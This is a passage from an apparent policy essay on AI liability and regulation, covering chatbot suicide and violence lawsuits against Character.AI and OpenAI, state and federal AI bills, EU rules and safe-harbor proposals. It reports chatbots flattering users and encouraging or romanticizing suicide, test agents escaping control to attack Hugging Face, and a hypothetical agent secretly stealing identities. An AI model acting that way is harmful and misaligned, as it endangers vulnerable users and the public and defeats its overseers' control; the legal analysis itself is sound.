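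Britain's Online Safety Act focuses more on content. Public support for it grew after the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who killed herself in November 2017 after seeing a large amount of material about self-harm and suicide. Parliament passed the act in 2023, and its main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. Platforms must keep pornography and content that encourages suicide or self-harm away from children, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue. These duties took effect almost eight years after Molly's death. The American states took less time to get from the first leaked documents to a settlement.

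Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep anyone under 16 from having an account, even if a parent agrees. Companies that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty. Parliament passed the law only about a year before it took effect. Platforms reported removing or restricting about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks, but that figure doesn't show how many children opened new ones.

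American states have tried similar rules, and judges have blocked many of them under the First Amendment. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, brought most of the challenges and won rulings against laws in California, Arkansas and Ohio, among others. But in 2025 a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a law on addictive feeds, and the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-check law while a challenge continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the law was probably unconstitutional. The U.S. Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the session ended without a House vote.

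Utah has tried both rules and lawsuits. In 2023 it passed a law that would have locked minors out of social media from 10:30 p.m. to 6:30 a.m. unless a parent agreed. After NetChoice sued, the legislature replaced it with a law requiring companies to turn off autoplay, endless scrolling and push notifications for minors. A federal judge blocked the new law in September 2024, before it took effect. Two years later Utah joined the Meta settlement, under which Facebook and Instagram will block minors in the state at night unless a parent lifts the block. The settlement does not restrict TikTok.

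## Lawsuits over AI chatbots, 2024 to 2026

Lawyers who had sued social media companies over the design of their apps soon made similar claims against the makers of AI chatbots. Chatbot makers can't easily rely on Section 230 because their own models generate the text. By early December 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faced 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco and suits by at least eleven states. No jury appears to have decided an injury case against a chatbot maker yet.

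### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For about ten months he had used Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented personalities, and he had grown attached to one based on *Game of Thrones*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders, and Google, where both founders had worked before starting the company. Her complaint, Garcia (2024), included claims for strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She said the app had posed as a real person and even a lover, and that her son's mental health had declined soon after he began using it.

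The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim, so Conway did not decide whether the app had harmed anyone when she ruled on May 21, 2025.

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. According to the legal news service MLex, Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold that their output is speech "at this stage", because the company had not explained why words strung together by an AI system should count as speech. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Her ruling left the constitutional question open until both sides had gathered evidence.

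Conway also ruled that the app is a product where a claim concerns defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Under that test, a missing age check is fairly clearly a defect and a character's opinion about death an idea. Training that makes a character affectionate is harder to classify, because it is a design choice that affects only what the character writes. Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the others go ahead, including those against Google.

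On its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free speech group FIRE calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory and notes that a company has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges do not have to follow it.

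### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists their claims, which include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. According to the complaint, Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, and OpenAI's moderation system later flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without anyone stepping in.

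OpenAI replied in November that Adam had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission. It said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it.

That month lawyers filed seven more suits, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs mainly accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

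In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of the cases so that one judge could manage them all, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), was issued over the Raines' opposition and paused the suits until a trial judge took over. Judge Ethan Schulman now has 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July that the number could reach 50 or more, Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

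The newer suits cover a wider range of injuries. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of conversation with ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, from which they are recovering. In late October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death. They say ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

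Some suits concern violence by people who had used ChatGPT. On February 10, 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families of the victims filed seven suits in April, saying OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but had not told the police (Michigan Public, 2026). Plaintiffs in later suits also allege that public relations officials overruled a safety team that wanted to report the account. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

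### Eleven states

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1, 2026. In its 83-page complaint, the state calls ChatGPT a dangerous product that has contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and seeks to make Altman personally liable. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) puts the possible penalties in the billions of dollars.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, but they share outside lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and the public by saying its products were safe when it had reason to know otherwise. The states also say that the company collected children's data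 without proper consent and made its models imitate human emotion to keep people using them.

Oregon followed on November 17, asking for stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion. Its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said no particular incident in the state had prompted the suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

Rayfield could sue without such an incident because consumer protection laws generally punish a misleading statement whether or not it injured anyone. Unlike a family seeking compensation for a death, the states can therefore avoid much of the argument over what caused it, as they did when they sued the tobacco companies over Medicaid bills.

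### Is a chatbot a product?

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families will have to rely mainly on negligence. If the court decides it is a product, they can also claim a design defect.

That would make little difference in states where the two tests are close, but California law is more generous to plaintiffs. A design there can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the Raines rely on this test, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. Under a second California test, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. That could matter a lot when the company holds nearly all the evidence about how it built the model.

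Whether a chatbot counts as a product also affects what evidence the jury hears. Courts usually don't let a plaintiff use a company's later safety improvements to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise put off making them. California's courts don't apply that rule to strict liability claims, so a jury deciding whether ChatGPT was defective might learn about the safeguards OpenAI added after Adam Raine's death.

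### What careful training would have been

Dana's expert could point to a $4 locking pin, but a language model has no such part. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers that the developer adjusted during training, so an expert would have to identify a change in training that would have prevented one bad answer without making others worse.

Plaintiffs have mostly dealt with this by criticizing the safeguards around the model, such as age checks, alerts to parents and rules for ending a conversation. They also cite the company's earlier policies. In their amended complaint, the Raines allege that OpenAI once told its models to refuse to discuss suicide, and in May 2024 told them to stay in the conversation instead. This is stronger evidence than an expert's guess, because OpenAI had already used the alternative. It doesn't settle which policy was safer, because some people in a crisis may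 do better if the chatbot keeps talking and urges them to get help.

In 2026 the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a more general solution in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Product liability law already has a malfunction doctrine. If the brakes fail on a new car, the driver can take the case to a jury without identifying the faulty part, because brakes on new cars don't normally fail. Ramakrishnan would add a similar rule to negligence law for cases where a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly violates people's legitimate expectations of safety. The plaintiff could then reach the jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless.

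The jury could still side with the developer, which could show how carefully it had trained and tested the model, and the plaintiff would still have to prove causation. But a judge could no longer dismiss the case just because the plaintiff couldn't explain what had gone wrong inside the model, and the developer would have a strong reason to produce its records.

One bad answer from a chatbot is weaker evidence of carelessness than one failed brake, because even a carefully trained model with hundreds of millions of users will probably give some terrible answers. This is a good reason to limit the rule to clear malfunctions, as Ramakrishnan does. Urging a teenager to die would surely count as one. The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, might be harder to classify. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), say that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted,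 into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. A jury that saw only the bleak philosophy might compare the chatbot to a book, but the complaint also says the chatbot romanticized death after he had asked whether he should kill himself, which is much closer to what the rule is meant to cover.

Ramakrishnan doesn't think better negligence law would be enough. He argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating their models' risks, and he calls for advance regulation as well.

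### Whether the chatbot caused the death

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the death. Many now make exceptions, especially if the defendant could have foreseen the suicide. Messages that a company's system flagged are good evidence that the company could have foreseen it.

The family must also show that the person would probably have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that is 1.2 million people. Some of them would die whatever ChatGPT wrote, and it may have helped others to survive. A jury therefore has to look closely at one person's history and conversations, as juries in tobacco cases had to do with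 each smoker. Chat logs give the jury a detailed record that was not available in the tobacco cases.

When a chatbot user attacks someone else, the user's crime comes between the chatbot and the injury. A woman sued OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defense looks weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases if OpenAI's staff did discuss calling the police. In another case, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a wrongful death suit for the coordinated state cases. The Daily Journal reported that one of his reasons was that OpenAI may have known different things about the risk of self-harm and the risk to others.

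### What the developers changed

While the suits were pending, the companies added many of the safeguards the plaintiffs wanted. The table lists the main changes and what preceded each one.

| Date | Change | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Character.AI announces a stricter model for minors and a reminder after an hour of use | A suit: Garcia filed hers the same day |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls | Suits: two Texas families had sued days earlier |
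| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made GPT-4o flatter users | Publicity: users had complained online |
| August 4, 2025 | OpenAI adds reminders to take a break | Publicity about users' delusions, three weeks before *Raine* |
| Late August 2025 | Meta trains its chatbots not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers | Publicity: Reuters had reported on Meta's internal rules for its chatbots |
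| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls, with alerts about teenagers in acute distress | A suit: *Raine*, five weeks earlier |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for users under 18 | Suits and publicity, then a California statute signed in October |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating which users are minors | A suit and publicity; the California statute had just taken effect |
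| February 2026 | OpenAI promises to report more threatening users to the police | Publicity about Tumbler Ridge, before the families sued |

OpenAI also retrained its models to handle crises better. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the version it released that August. The company designed and graded these tests itself.

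The dates don't prove that a lawsuit caused any of these changes. A single death can lead to a lawsuit, a newspaper investigation and a new bill within a few weeks. OpenAI announced its plan to estimate users' ages on September 16, 2025, three weeks after the Raines sued, but Adam's father and Megan Garcia also testified to a Senate committee that day (Garcia (2025) is her written statement). OpenAI may also have been working on parental controls before the Raines sued, since five weeks is a short time to build them.

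The table could also understate the effect of lawsuits. OpenAI added break reminders before *Raine* was filed, but ten months after Garcia sued a competitor, and OpenAI's lawyers had surely read her complaint. Meta's change shows that a company can act quickly after bad publicity alone, though Meta too had reason to expect lawsuits.

Lawsuits probably sped up at least the changes that followed within weeks of a filing. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors is harder to attribute. It probably greatly reduced use of the company's product, and by then the company was under pressure from families, regulators and legislators. Internal emails might show which source of pressure mattered most, but *Garcia* settled before a trial could have made them public.

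The dates also are not evidence that the changes protected anyone. Oregon alleges in its complaint that teenagers can easily get around the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI released recently. It also alleges that the app did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or eating disorders.

### Are courts too slow for AI?

Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend argues in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026) that litigation can't keep up with the AI industry. One example is the copyright suit that the New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. In the first months of 2026, the case went from docket entry 1,082, a request for some of Microsoft's chatbot logs, to entry 1,266, an argument about an expert's deposition. Over roughly the same period, the annualized revenue of the AI company Anthropic rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.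 It had been $4 billion in mid-2025.

By May the *Times* case had more than 1,300 docket entries, and the trial court was not close to a decision. Wilf-Townsend mainly worries that such delays affect who wins, because once a large part of the economy depends on training models with copyrighted text, few judges will want to rule that the practice was illegal all along. He thinks delay can also hold back useful products, because a hospital that doesn't know who would be liable for an AI system's mistake may decide not to use one. He recommends that lawmakers consider agency rules, clear safe harbors, independent auditors and faster court procedures.

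One reply is that a company may change its product long before a judgment, to limit future claims and look responsible to a jury. The chatbot cases offer some support for this. Conway ruled seven months after Garcia sued, and the case settled within fifteen months, and by then Character.AI had stopped offering minors open-ended chat.

The reply is less convincing for copyright, the subject of most of Wilf-Townsend's evidence. A developer can add an alert for parents in a few weeks without harming its business, but training a large model without copyrighted text would be very expensive. Companies threatened with lawsuits will tend to make the cheap changes and contest the rest.

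Early changes also leave the legal standard unclear. No court has yet decided what a careful developer must do when a user mentions suicide, so a new company has only its competitors' practices to copy. And the products change while the cases are pending. Many of the suits are about GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, the same month that the California court coordinated the first twelve cases. A verdict would come years after most people had stopped using the model, although it could still set a standard for later ones.

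### Harm to users and danger to the public

Most of these suits concern harms that happen often enough for a company to learn from them. OpenAI has dozens of complaints and a rough idea of how many of its users are in danger each week, so it can compare the estimated cost of another year of claims with the cost of better safeguards. It has no such record for a model that helps someone release a dangerous virus or shuts down a power grid. Better crisis responses and parental controls would do very little to prevent either.

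The Tumbler Ridge and Florida State cases are closer to the problem, since the victims had not agreed to OpenAI's terms. But each shooting had a limited number of victims, and a company as large as OpenAI can pay the damages.

Two suits from November 2026 deal more directly with danger to the public. California sued OpenAI on November 16 over a July incident in which AI agents the company was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, the company replied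 that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Four nonprofits had already prepared a suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. The nonprofits are seeking a court order instead of damages, so they don't need to show how much anyone has lost. However, they must persuade a judge to restrain five of the most valuable companies in the world, mostly because of the risk of future accidents.

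## Lawmakers weigh AI liability against AI rules, 2023 to 2026

Legislatures can restrain AI developers without waiting for a lawsuit, and they can decide who may sue and for what. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed doing both. Their framework, which never became law, would have required developers of the most advanced models to get a license from a new oversight body and would have let injured people sue those developers. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that combined safety duties with liability, but the governor vetoed it. Laws that California and New York have since passed mainly require developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents.

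### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. The bill would have required developers to test these models for safety before release, as The Hill reported, and also to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological attack that killed many people or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage.

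The state attorney general would have enforced these duties in court. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation, plus damages. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have considered how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers. The court could also have disregarded a company's structure if it had used subsidiaries to escape liability, a remedy economists suggest for judgment-proof firms.

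The bill moved closer to pure liability as lawmakers amended it. An April draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive reports of safety incidents. Lawmakers later replaced the division with a board, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. In July Anthropic asked lawmakers to stop deciding in advance what companies must do and to focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes that had happened. In August lawmakers made part of this change by narrowing the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm.

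OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. That can't have been his whole reason, because a year later he signed a law that uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The new law has no general duty to prevent catastrophes and much smaller penalties.

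### What California and New York require instead

That law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes its text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

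A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. The plan must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects its models from theft. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

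The company writes the plan itself, so it can limit what counts as a violation by promising little. The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Legislature.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But lawmakers narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, so the theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state may therefore never learn of some of the most informative near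 misses.

New York followed a similar course with its RAISE Act. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and signed the final version in March 2026.

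The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the main differences from SB 53 are that developers have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises from $1 million to $3 million after a first violation. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers, that can tighten the requirements within the limits of the act without a new statute.

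An injured person can't sue under either law. The RAISE Act explicitly rules it out, and under SB 53 only the attorney general can seek the penalties. However, SB 53 leaves existing rights intact, so someone hurt by a model can still bring an ordinary tort claim. Unlike the RAISE Act, SB 53 also lets safety employees sue an employer that punishes them for reporting a catastrophic risk, and employees who win can recover legal fees.

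### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act relies on advance rules and much larger fines. Since August 2, 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

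In 2022 the Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm caused by someone's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

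A revised Product Liability Directive survived and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. In California, OpenAI is still contesting whether such software is a product. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees both directives as attempts to help claimants who lack the evidence to prove what went wrong. Under the revised directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

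The directive still leaves large gaps in liability for AI catastrophes. Individuals can claim compensation under it for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but companies can't. If an AI system shut down a hospital's computers, injured patients might have a case, but the hospital would need another law to recover its own losses.

### Congress and the states

Congress has spent more effort on whether to stop the states from regulating AI than on AI liability. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, and in July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*,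 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies need a court or Congress to agree with them.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft came soon after Illinois legislators passed their own frontier AI safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

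The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that grew out of the draft, would require risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to a July press release on Capitol Releases. States could no longer impose their own duties on developers for disclosing catastrophic risks, auditing or reporting incidents. They could still enforce general laws that don't target AI, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The bill would probably displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act while leaving negligence claims alone. But Alexis Geier's airbag claim against Honda failed despite a savings clause, and a developer could similarly argue that a jury shouldn't demand more testing than the federal auditors did.

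Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by September 17 but none had reached the House floor. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Developers could challenge a decision to block a model in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published the bill's text, and they disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

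Two other federal bills deal with liability directly. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. By contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would make developers immune from most suits over errors by AI tools that professionals such as doctors use, provided the developers published enough information about the tools. As of early December 2026, none of these federal bills appears to have become law.

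### Should liability come first?

In May 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, van der Merwe and colleagues argued that lawsuits should support regulation and substitute for it until it exists. Three months later, Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be the main way to govern AI, with regulation filling the gaps. Weil argues that a developer profits from a risky model while other people bear much of the risk, and that making the developer pay for harm would push it to find precautions that no official has thought of.

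Both sides agree that AI companies know more about their models than regulators do. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges and juries may know too little to judge a developer's care, and that many of the experts who could help them have close ties to the companies. Weil would avoid this problem through strict liability, under which a jury would not have to judge the developer's care. That is a good answer for a harm such as a drained bank account, but it is less convincing for catastrophes, because Weil also wants juries to award punitive damages based on how much worse an accident could have been. He points out that regulators have to estimate the same risks before an accident has revealed anything about how the model fails.

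They also disagree about how courts would handle negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the threat of a negligence suit can push companies beyond what regulations require, especially if their competitors have adopted better practices. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, expects courts to ask much narrower questions. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. A court would similarly ask whether an AI company had used standard safety techniques, not whether it should have built the model.

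Van der Merwe and colleagues see advantages in speed on both sides. A court can judge a new kind of accident on its facts, while an agency has to keep rewriting its rules. But courts are slow, and most cases settle. Weil agrees that judges would develop the law too slowly, and he wants legislatures to establish strict liability by statute, so that companies know the rule before the first case. A statute would avoid the delay, but it needs a legislative majority, just as regulation does, and one of liability's main attractions is that courts can develop it without one. The California and New York legislatures passed disclosure requirements but not strict liability.

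Weil helped draft a narrow version for Rhode Island, SB 358. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly steals strangers' identities. The user may have done nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution the developer should have taken. To make the developer pay under the bill, the victims would have to show only that what the agent did would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

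Weil thinks liability should be easier to agree on than regulation, because legislators don't first have to agree on how dangerous AI is. A senator who thinks AI is fairly safe can support strict liability and expect it to cost developers little. His argument seems right for ordinary harms, although a senator who distrusts juries might still vote against strict liability.

Weil expects regulators to make some rules too strict and others too lax, and he doubts that any rules short of a ban could make very capable AI safe. For the same reason, he rejects the nuclear industry's liability cap as a model. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry more about mistakes by the companies. If several developers assess similar models, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to release first, and liability won't deter a company that sincerely believes its model is safe. An advance rule would apply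 to that company whatever it believes. Weil would require insurance, so that the company also has to convince an insurer.

Weil accepts that some dangers call for direct regulation. An AI company by itself probably can't protect its models from a hostile government's hackers. A court also wouldn't hold Meta liable if a model it gave away helped Chinese developers catch up and the competition then made OpenAI careless.

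Van der Merwe and colleagues have the better argument about the largest accidents, because even strict liability does little to deter a developer that cannot pay the damages. But Weil's argument is stronger for harms too varied for an agency to list in advance, such as the many crimes an AI agent might commit while trying to make money.

The free-market R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* argues that lawsuits are a poor way to govern AI. One company may build a model, another adapt it and a third sell it to the public, so a court could take years to decide which of them was responsible. By then the technology will have changed, and small companies may have run out of money for lawyers. R Street also says that 70% to 80% of US tort spending goes to lawyers and administration. That looks high, since the figure was 58% even for asbestos cases, but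 the cost objection is still serious.

R Street opposes the AI LEAD Act as too vague and prefers industry standards, voluntary certification and disclosure, so that customers can choose safer products. This approach could work for people who use a model, but it offers much less to someone whose identity an AI agent steals, because that person was never the developer's customer.

### When a safety plan becomes evidence

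Rules and lawsuits affect each other even when a law doesn't let victims sue under it. Suppose a developer publishes a plan under SB 53 promising to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. It skips the test to meet a launch date, and a terrorist uses the model in an attack. California can fine the company up to $1 million for breaking its own plan. The victims can't sue under SB 53, but they can bring a negligence claim and show the plan to the jury.

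The plan would help the victims because it shows that the company foresaw this kind of attack and considered the test a sensible precaution. Courts often excuse a company from responsibility for someone else's crime if it could not have foreseen it. If only the company's competitors had promised the test, their plans could still help, because courts treat a failure to follow industry practice as evidence of carelessness. The victims would still have to prove that the test would have led the company to fix the model or hold it back.

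The same possibility gives companies a reason to write vague plans and can discourage them from investigating their risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore suggest that legislators could require companies to investigate, or specify that investigating counts as evidence of care. SB 53 partly requires this by making large developers describe how they assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries of the results.

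### Protection from lawsuits in return for following rules

A developer that obeys every rule can still lose a negligence case. Some lawmakers and researchers would protect developers that comply, an arrangement called a safe harbor.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out the best-developed proposal. A government commission would license several private organizations to set safety standards. A developer could choose one of these organizations, submit to yearly audits and receive a certificate. In return, it could not be sued in tort for harm that users caused by misusing its model. The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit, gross negligence, or harm caused by a model that escaped from the developer's own computers.

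Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company just because the criminal used a phone, and he thinks AI will have too many uses for its developers to be liable for all of them. He also worries that one bad verdict from a jury with no expertise could set back the whole American industry. The telephone comparison is weak in one respect, because an AI model, unlike a phone, can help plan the fraud, and its developer can train it to refuse.

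Developers would be tempted to pick the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission cancel a negligent certifier's license, which would remove the protection from every company it had certified. Careful companies would then avoid a certifier known for accepting careless ones. But if the largest developers all used the same certifier, the government might hesitate to expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

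The scheme also depends on the threat of the lawsuits it would replace, because a developer has little reason to pay for certification unless it expects to lose cases without it. Protection from a trillion-dollar claim is worth hardly more to a developer than protection from a claim just large enough to bankrupt it. Ball mentions a variant in which the protection would not apply above a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. That would preserve liability for the most serious accidents, though victims could recover only what the developer could pay.

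A safe harbor can also turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Suppose a rule requires two safety tests, and engineers then discover a third that catches a serious danger. A company that skips the third test would ordinarily risk losing a negligence case, especially once its competitors have adopted the test. A complete safe harbor would protect the company from that liability until someone updates the rule. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that this would freeze safety practices while the field is still learning what works.

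The economic model of Kolstad and colleagues leads to the same concern. Without the threat of lawsuits, legislators would need a stricter rule, and nobody yet knows the ideal level of care for frontier AI. Developers would keep more of their incentive to improve under a weaker form of protection, in which courts presume that a certified developer was careful but let a victim prove otherwise.

### Amodei's proposals

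In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much stronger advance rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law requiring frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their labs. The government could block dangerous training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His proposal is a large change of emphasis from 2024, when Anthropic asked California to focus on responsibility after a catastrophe.

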